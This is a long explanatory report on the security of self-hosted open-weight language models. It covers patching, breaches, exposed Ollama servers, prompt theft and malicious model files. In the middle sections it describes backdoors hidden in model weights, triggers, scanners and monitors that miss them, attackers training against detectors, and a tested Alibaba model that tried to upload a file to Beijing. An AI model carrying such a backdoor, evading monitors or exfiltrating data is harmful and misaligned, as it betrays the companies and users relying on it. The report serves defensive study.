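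A small team often can't patch flaws as fast as it needs to. The Deep View's *How Anthropic models made easy prey of 3 enterprises* cites the security company CrowdStrike as saying that attackers went after 88% of known flaws within two days. The figure probably covers only flaws that attackers did exploit, since they never use most known flaws. By comparison, organisations typically took 43 days in 2025 to fix flaws in CISA's catalogue.

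The company also has to maintain the model's safeguards. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without affecting task performance, Help Net Security reports. An engineer who compresses the contract assistant and tests only its accuracy would therefore miss any loss of protection.

Some companies could pay for this security work with what they save by switching to open-weight models. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. But a company that switches to save money may be reluctant to spend much of the savings on security staff.

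Paying a specialist doesn't guarantee that the work gets done, either. NEAR AI, which sells private inference as a service, left an administrative interface without a password for months after a volunteer pointed this out.

### "More risk by definition"

"I can't talk for open models," Anthropic's head of international, Guillaume Princen, told Bloomberg TV in Dublin in October 2026. "But by definition, there's more risk with them." Cybernews and others have shortened this to "more risk by definition".

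Princen has a commercial interest in this view. In *Open-source AI models carry more cybersecurity risks*, Bergen and Mackenzie describe him as Anthropic's top sales executive outside the United States and note that the company expected to go public and faced growing competition from open-weight models.

His argument doesn't depend on his motives, though. Centrum.cz's *Otevřené modely AI nikdo nevypne, varuje Anthropic* explains his point that once a developer publishes weights, it can no longer cut off a copy, force anyone to install a fix or stop people using a version that turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI admits much the same in the documentation for its own open-weight models, and Casper and colleagues also warn that people can modify such models at will and use them without oversight. Anthropic doesn't want to ban open-weight models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July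 that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*.

Mazin Gilbert, who runs the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, replied that open and closed models both have vulnerabilities. He told Cybernews that everyone can see the flaws in open models, which also makes it possible to fix them. This is true of the inference software, whose code anyone can read, but much less so of the weights. Gilbert also said that a business has to secure the system around the model, whichever kind it uses.

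NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* similarly argues that security depends on identity, permissions, guardrails and logs, not just on whether the weights are open. NVIDIA has a commercial interest too, since companies that run their own models need graphics processors.

Vishal Misra, a computing dean at Columbia University, criticises Anthropic more directly. In Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley*, he says the company's warnings scare the public, which helps it get favourable regulation. An Anthropic spokeswoman defended its steps as necessary to keep models safe.

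Princen is right that nobody can recall published weights, which makes it harder to stop criminals from misusing them. But for a company running a model for its own employees, the lack of a recall means that the developer can't push out a fix, and also that nobody can switch off the contract assistant as the government order switched off Fable 5. Whether the company is at more risk overall depends on how well it does the work a provider would otherwise do.

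### Break-ins at providers

Providers also secure their systems imperfectly. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's internal business systems. Its researchers first tried for several days to break in themselves and failed. They then used AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

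Cathedral says the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal Slack messages. Anthropic confirms that they entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. The agents did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also switched off the affected services until their suppliers confirmed the flaws were fixed, according to Inc. Russia, which summarises a Washington Post report. The companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral broke the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings, called them serious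 and said Anthropic could have managed its third-party software better.

Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) reports a similar case at OpenAI in July, when researchers from Hacktron AI entered the company's internal systems through flaws in its developer community and received a reward.

The Anthropic intrusion exposed some customer information, but it is not evidence that outsiders can read customers' prompts. The intruder got into the sales software but could not reach the systems that run Claude. A company that runs its own model also uses outside software for sales and personnel, and should check that its inference servers are as well separated from that software.

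### A model's country of origin

Worries about Chinese models often combine two questions: who trained the weights and where the prompts go. South Korea temporarily removed the DeepSeek chatbot, a hosted service, from its app stores over allegations that the developer had sent user data to China without consent. Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase run Chinese open-weight models in live systems, Straight Arrow News reports. A company can do this without sending prompts to the developer, because a model hosted locally or by a third party doesn't automatically contact its maker, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute cited by Silicon Sands News.

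The weights could still contain a backdoor. Silicon Sands News says no public evidence establishes one in any named Chinese open-weight model. Cohere's October test, in which an Alibaba model tried to upload a file to Beijing, comes the closest to such evidence, but behavior learned in training probably explains the result. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a well-made backdoor would be hard to find.

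Banning Chinese publishers would be a poor defence. Some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models are built on Alibaba's Qwen weights, so a model from an American publisher may be derived from a Chinese one. Silicon Sands News points out that a buyer who checks only nationality could still accept a backdoored adapter from a domestic seller. Signature checks and network limits work the same way for models from any country.

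A model's origin can also matter because a government customer may forbid certain suppliers, or because the developer's political assumptions can affect the model's answers. Provos complains that American models reflect a view of political balance that other countries may not share. Such assumptions would make little difference to an assistant that looks up notice periods.

### How to tell who would run the model better

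Hosting the contract assistant in-house is safer only if the company runs the controls better than the provider would. The company can judge this by measuring how well it runs them and asking the provider about the same points.

| Measure | How the company counts it | What to ask a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Patch delay | Days from the release of a fix until the last live server has it | How long the last few serious fixes took |
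| Models verified | Share of live models whose signature the server checked when it last started | Whether it can prove which weights it is running |
| Standing access | People who could read prompts or change a live model tonight without approval | How many of its staff could do the same |
| Alert response | Minutes from a serious alert until somebody acts, including at weekends | What response time it guarantees |
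| Replacement time | Days needed to move the assistant to another model or host with acceptable answers | How much notice it gives before changing or retiring a model |

The company should measure patch delay until the last server has the fix, because an attacker needs only one unpatched server. To calculate the share of verified models, it needs a complete list of all its models, and it should count any unlisted ones found on laptops as unverified. The count of people with standing access should include anyone who can obtain a program's credentials, since the agent at Hugging Face used those more than any employee's account.

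Alert response is worth testing on a weekend. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day. Silicon Sands News recommends testing how long it takes to replace a model. A reasonable target is 18 days, which is how long Fable 5 was unavailable.

Providers rarely publish these figures, so the comparison will be incomplete. Public comparisons cover models more than hosting. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs a safety index that compares open-weight and closed models on both harmful and legitimate requests, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The index can help a company choose a model, but not decide whether to host it or leave it to a provider.

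Suppose a company takes 20 days to patch its servers, verifies four of its ten models and gives 15 engineers standing access. A provider that patches within two days and limits its own staff's access would probably run the contract assistant more safely. If the company cut its patch delay to two days, verified every model and removed the standing access, the case for hosting the assistant itself would be stronger, because it could keep the contracts in-house without leaving them on badly run servers.

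A company can make different choices for different tasks. Provos recommends open-weight models for live systems and closed ones for offline work such as testing. A company with poor figures might do better using a provider for most everyday questions and one local model for documents that can't be sent outside the company. Two engineers may be able to look after one inference server even if they can't look after ten. The local model could also help investigate a break-in if the company kept it separate from the systems under attack.

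## Whether testing or inspection can show that a model has been altered

If a company could prove that a model was harmless, it could relax many of the limits on what the model can reach. It would have to show that the model was sound when its publisher released it and that the company's copy has not changed since. A company can often determine with certainty whether its copy has changed, but nobody can yet determine with certainty whether the original was sound.

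### Comparing two copies of a model

A company that has a hash from a source it trusts can tell whether a file has changed by comparing that hash with the file's own. Without a trusted hash, it can look for a second copy that the same attacker probably couldn't reach, such as one that a partner downloaded months earlier. The two files may have different hashes only because they use different formats, so an engineer should load both and compare the weights number by number. If the weights match, either nobody changed them or somebody changed both copies in the same way. The engineer has to compare the chat template, tokenizer and configuration separately.

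This comparison doesn't work if one copy is compressed. A common method stores each weight in 4 bits, which allow only 16 values, and adds a scale for each small block of weights, so almost every number differs slightly from the original. The engineer can instead compress the original in the same way and check that the result is identical, but this requires knowing exactly how the publisher did it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of compressed GGUF models and found none that recorded enough to repeat the compression exactly. All of them left out details of the software build, such as compiler settings, which matter because the compression program searches for the best scale for each block, and tiny rounding differences can change its choice.

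For four of the repositories, the published details were not enough to reproduce any of the main 4-bit files. Once the researchers worked out the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on ordinary processors. When an exact match isn't possible, harmless differences can mask random changes to about 0.2% of the weights, and a carefully placed edit can go undetected by the statistical test. BadEngram needed to change only 0.019% of a model's weights, so an approximate match is weak evidence that a model is unaltered. A company can avoid the problem by downloading the signed original and compressing it itself.

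### Comparing answers

A customer of a hosted open-weight model can see only its answers, but can send the same prompts to a trusted copy, with random sampling turned off for both, and compare the results. However, even an unchanged model can still give different answers to the same prompt. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model produced 80 different outputs when it received the same input 1,000 times.

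Rounding can make an unaltered model give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors add numbers in an order that depends on the type of card and on how many requests they are handling together. When two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Compression has a similar effect because it changes the weights slightly.

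Karvonen and colleagues feed the provider's answer into a trusted copy of the model and check, token by token, whether the copy would have made the same choice after the same text with the same random seed. Each check uses the provider's own preceding text, so an early mismatch doesn't affect the later checks. More than 98% of tokens matched when nothing was wrong. The method detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect. For one model, a small increase in the randomness setting was hard to distinguish from the normal difference between two types of graphics card.

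Some providers also disclose the probability of each possible next token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) used these probabilities to detect a single step of fine-tuning from requests for just one token of output. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) points out that more sensitive tests also pick up more hardware noise, which testers have to measure and allow for.

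Customers have some reason to check whether a hosted model has been altered. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which a third of the hosted Llama services tested deviated from the reference weights. A difference doesn't prove sabotage, because the provider may have compressed the model to save money.

A match doesn't rule out sabotage either, because the test covers only the prompts that the tester sent. If none of them contains the trigger, a model altered by Microsoft's Lazarus method would give nearly the same probabilities as before, and so would one with an altered chat template.

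### What a clean set of tests proves

Even a company that has the file its publisher released needs to know whether the model is sound. If the model fails on a share p of requests, the chance that n randomly chosen requests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A company that runs n such tests without a failure can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 tests. The Alibaba model that tried to upload a file to Beijing did so in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, so a tester would have needed at least 300,000 actions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

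This limit applies only to requests like those in the test, and an attacker will choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to use. If the trigger is five random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, random guesses will match it on average once in 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, tries. At a million guesses a second, that would take about 300 billion years. The contract assistant could pass 3,000 tests, have a failure rate well under 0.1% on employees' questions, and still behave as the attacker intended every time the trigger appeared.

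Many backdoors can be activated without the exact trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors with a five-token trigger and then tested parts of it. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. A tester could try every token in the vocabulary, but an attacker could train the model to ignore partial triggers.

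Tests that resemble real work can also find triggers that depend on a topic or on the length of a conversation, like those in the Red Hat and MetaBackdoor demonstrations. The tests should therefore include long conversations and realistic confidential documents, and testers should check tool calls as well as answers.

### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

Better tests can't find every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable in practice if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by changing the application very slightly. The backdoor is undetectable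 if no efficient program can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Efficient means that the program's running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible input.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that a company training a classifier for a bank can hide a backdoor in it if the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions. The company adds a component that treats part of each application as a message and another part as a digital signature. When the signature is valid, the component takes over the decision. To find an application that activates it, the bank would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes, as does most of modern cryptography, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This method doesn't disguise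 the component in the weights, so an engineer who inspected them might notice it, but still couldn't produce a working trigger.

They also proved a stronger result: the bank can't detect the backdoor even if it can read all the weights and training data. This applies to simple networks with one hidden layer and a random first set of weights. In their main example, each unit in the layer takes the cosine of a weighted sum of the input. The dishonest company chooses weights that look random but contain a secret pattern. Adding the key to any input shifts every sum by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every unit's output changes sign, which reverses the decision. To tell these weights from random ones, the bank would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are too hard to solve in practice.

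### How far the theorem applies to language models

The signature method could in principle also work in language models, and other researchers have built cryptographic circuits into the weights of transformers, the type of network that most language models use. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that those circuits aren't fully undetectable to someone who can read the weights.

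The stronger result doesn't cover ordinary language models. Its proof requires the first set of weights to stay as the attacker drew them, but developers normally adjust all of a language model's weights during training. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended the idea to networks with many layers in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, but the first layer must still be random and frozen. They also point out that in the cosine example, someone without the key can efficiently find more powerful changes to the input than the key provides.

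In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) came closer to real systems by hiding backdoors in trained image classifiers, including transformers. The attack worked more than 93% of the time on a standard set of small images. Their proof of undetectability compares the altered model with versions of the original that have random noise added to the weights, so a company with the original's hash could still detect the change.

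*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) describes a way to backdoor language models using obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it does its job. Bogdanov and colleagues say such constructions are far from practical. An attacker today therefore has no practical, proven way to hide a backdoor in an ordinary language model from everyone who can inspect its weights. Scanners may be able to find such backdoors, but this isn't guaranteed.

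*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives defenders more hope. It considers attacks in which a model learns its trigger only through the labels on poisoned training examples, which mark the inputs that should activate the backdoor. If the model can learn the trigger this way, a defender with as many of these examples can repeat the training and learn it too.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With a learnable secret rule, the backdoored models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. With a cryptographic rule, both were at about 50%, no better than chance. However, the defender needs examples of triggers, and may have none until after an attack. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, as in Lazarus.

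### Scanners that have found backdoors

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft doesn't need to know the trigger or what the backdoor does. It does need the model's files, and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, then lets it write freely under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often repeat the training examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
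2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in the output.
3. It adds pieces of these strings to ordinary prompts and scores the effect. A real trigger tends to make the output less random and very different from normal, and the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the answers enough.

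The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor made them repeat a fixed sentence. It gave no false alarms on 13 clean models, although with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. It found five of six models that wrote insecure code when given the trigger. BAIT, an earlier scanner, found fewer backdoors when the Microsoft team ran it on the same kinds of model.

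The method depends on the model revealing its poisoned training examples, which may not happen if the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about fiction such as Harry Potter. Of 512 passages that the model generated freely, only one related to the backdoor, and that passage wouldn't have activated it. This tested only the scanner's premise, but the scanner's later steps can't find a trigger that never appears in the output.

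Other methods read activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a prompt. A probe is a simple formula that combines these numbers into a score. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes that detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave. Their AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Some of the probes were trained without examples of the trigger. But a probe can only detect a backdoor once the trigger is in the prompt, so it is more useful as an alarm on a live server than as a check before deployment.

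*LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly, in models with 1 and 8 billion weights, but the researchers already knew the triggers. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the harmful action to its trigger. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

An attacker can also hide a backdoor in activations that a monitor doesn't read. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) examines a monitor that couldn't detect changes along 640 of 768 dimensions in GPT-2, a small, older language model. Adapters without backdoors use those dimensions too, so activity there isn't evidence of a backdoor. The paper proposes that publishers build adapters that read only what the monitor can detect, and prove mathematically that they do. The proof would rule out backdoors hidden this way, but not backdoors in general.

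The newest method, from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), uses only the weights to calculate a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to belong to a trigger. The top-ranked token was correct for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, and for 10 of 12 when the attacker retrained the relevant layers on clean data to hide the evidence. When the attacker instead trained the model specifically to defeat the statistic, the method failed on both backdoors tested, and both backdoors still worked every time.

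| Method | Tested on | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed sentence | 41 backdoored and 13 clean models | 36 found, no false alarms | The triggers were fixed strings |
| Microsoft's scanner, insecure code | 6 backdoored models | 5 found | It needs a way to score how insecure the code is |
| BAIT, as run by Microsoft | Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B models | 92% and 77% found | It works only for fixed outputs |
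| Activation probes | Deliberately backdoored models | AUROC above 99% | The trigger has to be in the prompt |
| Khilar's statistic | SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium | 14 of 14 triggers found, but 0 of 2 when the attacker trained against it | An attacker who knows the method can defeat it |

### What a clean scan entitles a company to believe

Suppose one in 100 models from some source has a simple backdoor of the kind in Microsoft's main test. If a scanner finds 88% of these and gives no false alarms, about one in 800 of the models that pass will still have a backdoor. This reduction applies only to that kind of backdoor. If the attacker used a topic as the trigger, or trained the model to defeat the scanner, the risk after a clean scan could still be close to one in 100.

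A clean scan is evidence against simple backdoors with fixed triggers if the scanner's makers tested it on similar models. Microsoft tested its scanner only on models with up to 14 billion weights, and many models that companies use are much larger. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence. A clean result is a good reason to choose a model over an unscanned one, but it does little to justify giving a coding agent passwords or open internet access.

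### A blind contest

In most of these experiments, the researchers planted the backdoors they were looking for, or at least knew what kind to expect. A blind contest would be a better test. Independent teams would plant backdoors in some models and fine-tune others on harmless data, and an organiser would mix them and give them to inspectors without saying how many had backdoors. The teams should use a range of methods, including poisoning training data, editing weights directly and adding adapters. They would have to show the organiser that each backdoor worked before the inspectors received the models.

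The contest would need two rounds. In the first, the attackers wouldn't know which scanners the inspectors planned to use. In the second, they could study the scanners and train against them, as Khilar did. Some inspectors should also receive the original model, so that comparing their results with the others' shows how much a trusted copy helps.

A scanner would have to check about 300 clean models without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that its false alarm rate is below 1%. Using small models would make this affordable, since ProjectDiscovery trained its backdoored model for about $8, but the test should also include some large ones.

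If inspectors still found nine in ten backdoors in the second round, with few false alarms, companies could reasonably relax some limits on models that pass. If the detection rate fell close to zero, as it did in Khilar's small test, scanning would still catch careless attackers, but companies would have to keep limiting what every model can access.

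## Which of these attacks have happened, and how often

A company deciding where to focus its defenses needs to know how often attackers plant backdoors compared with how often attacks involve malicious files, open servers or dishonest engineers. No single record covers all of these. The evidence comes from repository scans, internet scans, decoy servers and victims' own accounts, which reveal some kinds of attack much better than others.

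### Malicious code in model files

In *Models Are Codes* (2024), Zhao, Hou and colleagues searched a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Their scanner extracts any code from a model file without running it and follows what the code does with data. For example, it looks for code that reads a computer's settings and sends them to an outside address. The researchers also reviewed suspicious code by hand.

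The researchers found 91 malicious models among 705,991, or about one in 7,800. Of these, 76 used pickle or a similar format. The other 15 used a feature of Keras, a library for building neural networks, that lets a model contain custom code. They also found nine malicious loading scripts among 176,386 datasets, including one that stole passwords saved in the Chrome browser.

Some of the 91 models were researchers' demonstrations that did no direct harm, so fewer than 91 were harmful. The demonstrations are hard to tell apart from the harmful models. One account had published ten models labelled "for research use", with warnings not to download them, but they still connected to outside machines when loaded. The code in one resembled code that the software company JFrog had earlier found in another Hugging Face model. The publisher may have meant no harm, but anyone who ignored the warning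 could have lost control of their computer.

Counts of "unsafe" files can be far higher than counts of malicious ones. The first stage of Zhao and colleagues' scan flagged 4,639 uses of risky functions, but they found only 100 malicious models and datasets. About 91% of the flagged uses involved a single function, and they found no malicious use of it. A security company that published only the first-stage total could have reported thousands of dangers.

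An engineer who picked 50 of these models at random would have had about a 0.6% chance of getting at least one of the 91. Companies mostly choose well-known models, so their risk was probably lower, except when an engineer mistyped a name. The scan dates from July 2024 and could find only the kinds of attack its makers had thought of. Malicious models can also get past a scanner, as the two nullifAI files did in 2025.

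Malicious code has done more documented damage through ordinary software packages than through model files. Researchers linked the data stolen after the altered LiteLLM releases of March 2026 to more than 2,000 corporate domains. A company that inspects its models carefully but installs the latest version of every package is still exposed to the more common kind of attack.

### How many servers are exposed

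An exposed server is one that anybody on the internet can reach. Published totals range from about a thousand to a million.

| Scan | What it counted | Total | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos, 2025 | Ollama servers listed by Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines | Just over 1,100 | About 20% were hosting models |
| SentinelLABS and Censys, 2026 | Ollama hosts seen at any time in 293 days | 175,108 | About 23,000 appeared repeatedly |
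| Intruder, 2026 | Services on hosts named in public certificate records | 1 million | 31% of the 5,200 or so Ollama servers tested answered a prompt |
| Mysterium VPN, 2026 | AI endpoints, the addresses where AI services accept requests | 36,769 | 2% had an HTTP authentication gate |
| Rapid7, 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama servers | 7,675 | 4,209 had traces of strangers |

The largest count of Ollama servers comes from *Silent Brothers*, a study by Censys, which maps the internet, and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. It counts every host seen over nearly ten months, including the 36% that appeared only once. The 13% that appeared more than 100 times produced nearly 76% of the observations. These are the 23,000 hosts in the table, and their number is a better estimate of how many servers stay open long enough to matter.

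Address changes may also inflate the running total. More than half of the hosts were on networks run by telecom companies, which include home internet providers. These companies commonly give customers new addresses from time to time. If 1,000 home computers each got a new address every 30 days, a scanner that identified hosts by address would count nearly 10,000 hosts in 293 days.

The scans also differ in where they found hosts. China accounted for just over 30% of the hosts in the SentinelLABS study (The Hacker News, 2026). In Rapid7's scan, Germany came first with 17%, followed by China with 15% (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*). These differences are too large for one scan to be just a larger sample of the same population.

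The security company Intruder started from certificate transparency logs, the public records of the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections. This method favours servers with a web address, which are more likely to belong to organisations, and misses machines such as a home computer without one. Intruder sent the word "Hello" to each Ollama server that listed a model, and about 1,600 replied, according to an article it contributed to The Hacker News. That is a tiny fraction of the million services in the article's headline, but a reply proves that a stranger can use the model, whereas a reachable service may still require a password.

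*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports Mysterium VPN's finding that 2% of the endpoints had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires credentials before a web server shows anything. The other 98% were not necessarily open to everyone, because software can also check an access key later or show its own login page.

Some exposed servers are decoys that researchers set up to record attacks. Rapid7 warned that exposure figures should leave out likely decoys, according to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*.

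The companies behind the 2026 scans all sell security or privacy products, so they benefit from large numbers. The counts can still be accurate, but this incentive probably influences which ones reach the headlines. SentinelLABS reported both 175,000 hosts and a lasting core of 23,000, and the larger figure got more coverage.

A company can't work out its own risk from these totals, because nobody has counted the servers that are properly closed. Growth is also hard to judge from separate scans. Most of the 160-fold rise from Cisco's 1,100 to SentinelLABS's 175,108 a few months later must come from the change of method. Censys has compared its own figures over time and found an increase of more than 60% in nine months (Underhill, 2026, *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*).

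The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that Wiz tested 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways and found that 294 accepted the publicly known example administrator key. That key gave access to the credentials for the owner's AI providers, and in Wiz's tests it also provided a way into cloud accounts.

### What strangers do with an open server

*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that the fraud-detection company Vectoral put online in late October 2026. They imitated badly configured LiteLLM, Ollama and vLLM servers. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses.

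In about 76% of the requests, visitors only checked which models and software versions a server had. In another 7.5%, they looked for passwords and configuration files, and in 5.8% they used the model without permission. Many visitors sent a riddle with different numbers each time to check that a real model was answering and that it was the one the server advertised.

These checks make sense for someone who plans to sell access. Bob Rudis of GreyNoise, a security company that also runs decoys, said in IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026) that an index of open models would be valuable to brokers.

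In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, a report for the security company Pillar, Cohen and Fogel (2026) traced a business that sells access to hijacked AI servers and accounts. Automated scanners find open servers. Two to eight hours later, on average, other machines test whether the models work and how good their answers are. A website then sells access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price, and takes PayPal and cryptocurrency. The owners of the servers and accounts pay for the customers' use.

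Pillar, which sells protection against these attacks, recorded 35,000 attack sessions in this period, about 972 a day. All of them were on its own decoys, so they show that attackers are active but not how many companies lost money.

Other intruders use the free model as part of a larger attack. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that three operators connected hacking tools to the company's decoy servers between March and May 2026. Sysdig describes a similar case in which the intruder did not need to exploit a software flaw, because the Ollama server accepted requests from anyone. An attacker pays nothing to use a hijacked server and has no usage limit, and the server's records point to its owner.

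Rapid7's scan of 10 November gives some idea of how often strangers reach servers that aren't known decoys. The company checked the list of models on each open Ollama server and found names that an owner would be unlikely to choose on 54.8% of the servers. Some names included the server's own address, apparently so that a scanner could recognise the server later. On 1,817 servers, somebody had loaded a model from a bare IP address, which also lets whoever controls that address see that the server accepts outside commands.

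The names on 55 servers suggested attempts to read password files, but Rapid7 couldn't tell whether any had succeeded. It sent no prompts to the models, so it doesn't know how many servers strangers used. This is still the strongest finding in the group because it is based on traces that visitors left, not just on servers being open to access.

### Stolen prompts at hosting companies

HD Moore, chief research officer at the security firm Dragos, tested whether anyone was stealing prompts from companies that host models. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarises Ars Technica, describes how Moore sent nearly 2 million requests containing fake secrets, such as working test keys for Amazon's cloud. Each secret went to one provider in one request, so Moore could trace any key that was later used to the request it came from.

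Attackers reused hundreds of the keys, some within hours, and Moore found signs of break-ins at three or more hosting providers. Some stolen prompts came from requests that the provider had rejected before they reached a model, which suggests that the attackers were copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems. If so, checking the weights would not have revealed the attack.

OpenRouter dropped three providers after researchers caught months of prompt theft, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). OpenRouter also removed 125 endpoints from the group it lists as keeping no customer data.

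Moore's method provides better evidence than a scan of open ports because it detects actual theft, and it works without the provider's cooperation. A company could plant a few fake credentials in its own contract assistant's prompts and logs and set an alert for any attempt to use them. Moore advises companies to run models on their own infrastructure where they can, and otherwise to buy directly from a large provider. Running models in-house would be the worse option for a company whose own servers are open to the internet.

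### Excess permissions and insiders

The Hugging Face intrusion and Microsoft's 86-second case are well documented, and in both the intruder used permissions that the container or its machine already had. NEAR AI's attacker also moved from an inference server to other systems. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they come from victims' records, which show what the intruders did. Port scans can't show this. Excess permissions matter more as break-ins become more common, although they don't let anyone in.

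Even fewer cases involve insiders: the ByteDance intern in 2024 and the two unapproved changes to Grok's prompt in 2025. They are an unusual sample, because Grok was posting in public, while a company that catches an engineer altering an internal assistant has little reason to announce it. The known cases are enough to justify a second reviewer for prompt changes, but they provide almost no evidence of how many engineers misuse their access.

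### Altered weights in real use

ProjectDiscovery, Microsoft, Red Hat and others demonstrated backdoors in experiments. Cohere tested an Alibaba model but did not establish that it had a backdoor. The incidents examined here include no established case of a backdoor outside an experiment, but this does not prove that none has occurred.

Attackers have at least tried to tamper with models on servers. About 0.7% of the requests to Vectoral's decoys, from 342 addresses, were attempts to use model-management or administrator features. In some of them, attackers tried to replace the model being served. Lenhard points out that whoever controls the model's answers could change an agent's tool calls to attack the computers of developers using it. In another campaign, attackers tried to save a version of the model with instructions never to refuse a request.

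Swapping a whole model is much cruder than editing seven neurons and requires no knowledge of neural networks, only a server that accepts management commands from strangers. Rapid7 also found 1,190 servers that listed the names of the same three well-known closed models, which were probably small models that somebody had renamed. This suggests that visitors are already adding mislabelled models to other people's servers, though it isn't evidence of altered weights.

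The easiest version of the attack therefore depends on the same mistake as the resale business, which is leaving a server open to outsiders. insecurestack warns in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* that strangers can delete or create models on an open Ollama server, and that its owner would notice only by checking. Blocking outside access prevents both attacks.

### Whether missing cases mean missing attacks

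Some attacks are much easier to see than others, so the number of public cases is a poor measure of how common they are.

| Kind of attack | Best evidence of real use | How somebody would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Use of open servers | Traces on 4,209 of 7,675 open Ollama servers | Anyone can scan the internet |
| Theft of prompts or keys from servers | Moore's test keys, and the LiteLLM and NEAR AI break-ins | Planted keys, or the victim's logs |
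| Excess permissions after a break-in | Hugging Face and Microsoft's 86-second case | The victim's logs, if the victim publishes them |
| Malicious code in model files | Up to 91 among 705,991 models | Anyone can scan a public repository |
| Misuse by insiders | ByteDance and xAI | A colleague notices, or the result is public |
| Altered weights | Attempts to swap models on decoy servers | A hash check, or strange behaviour after the trigger |

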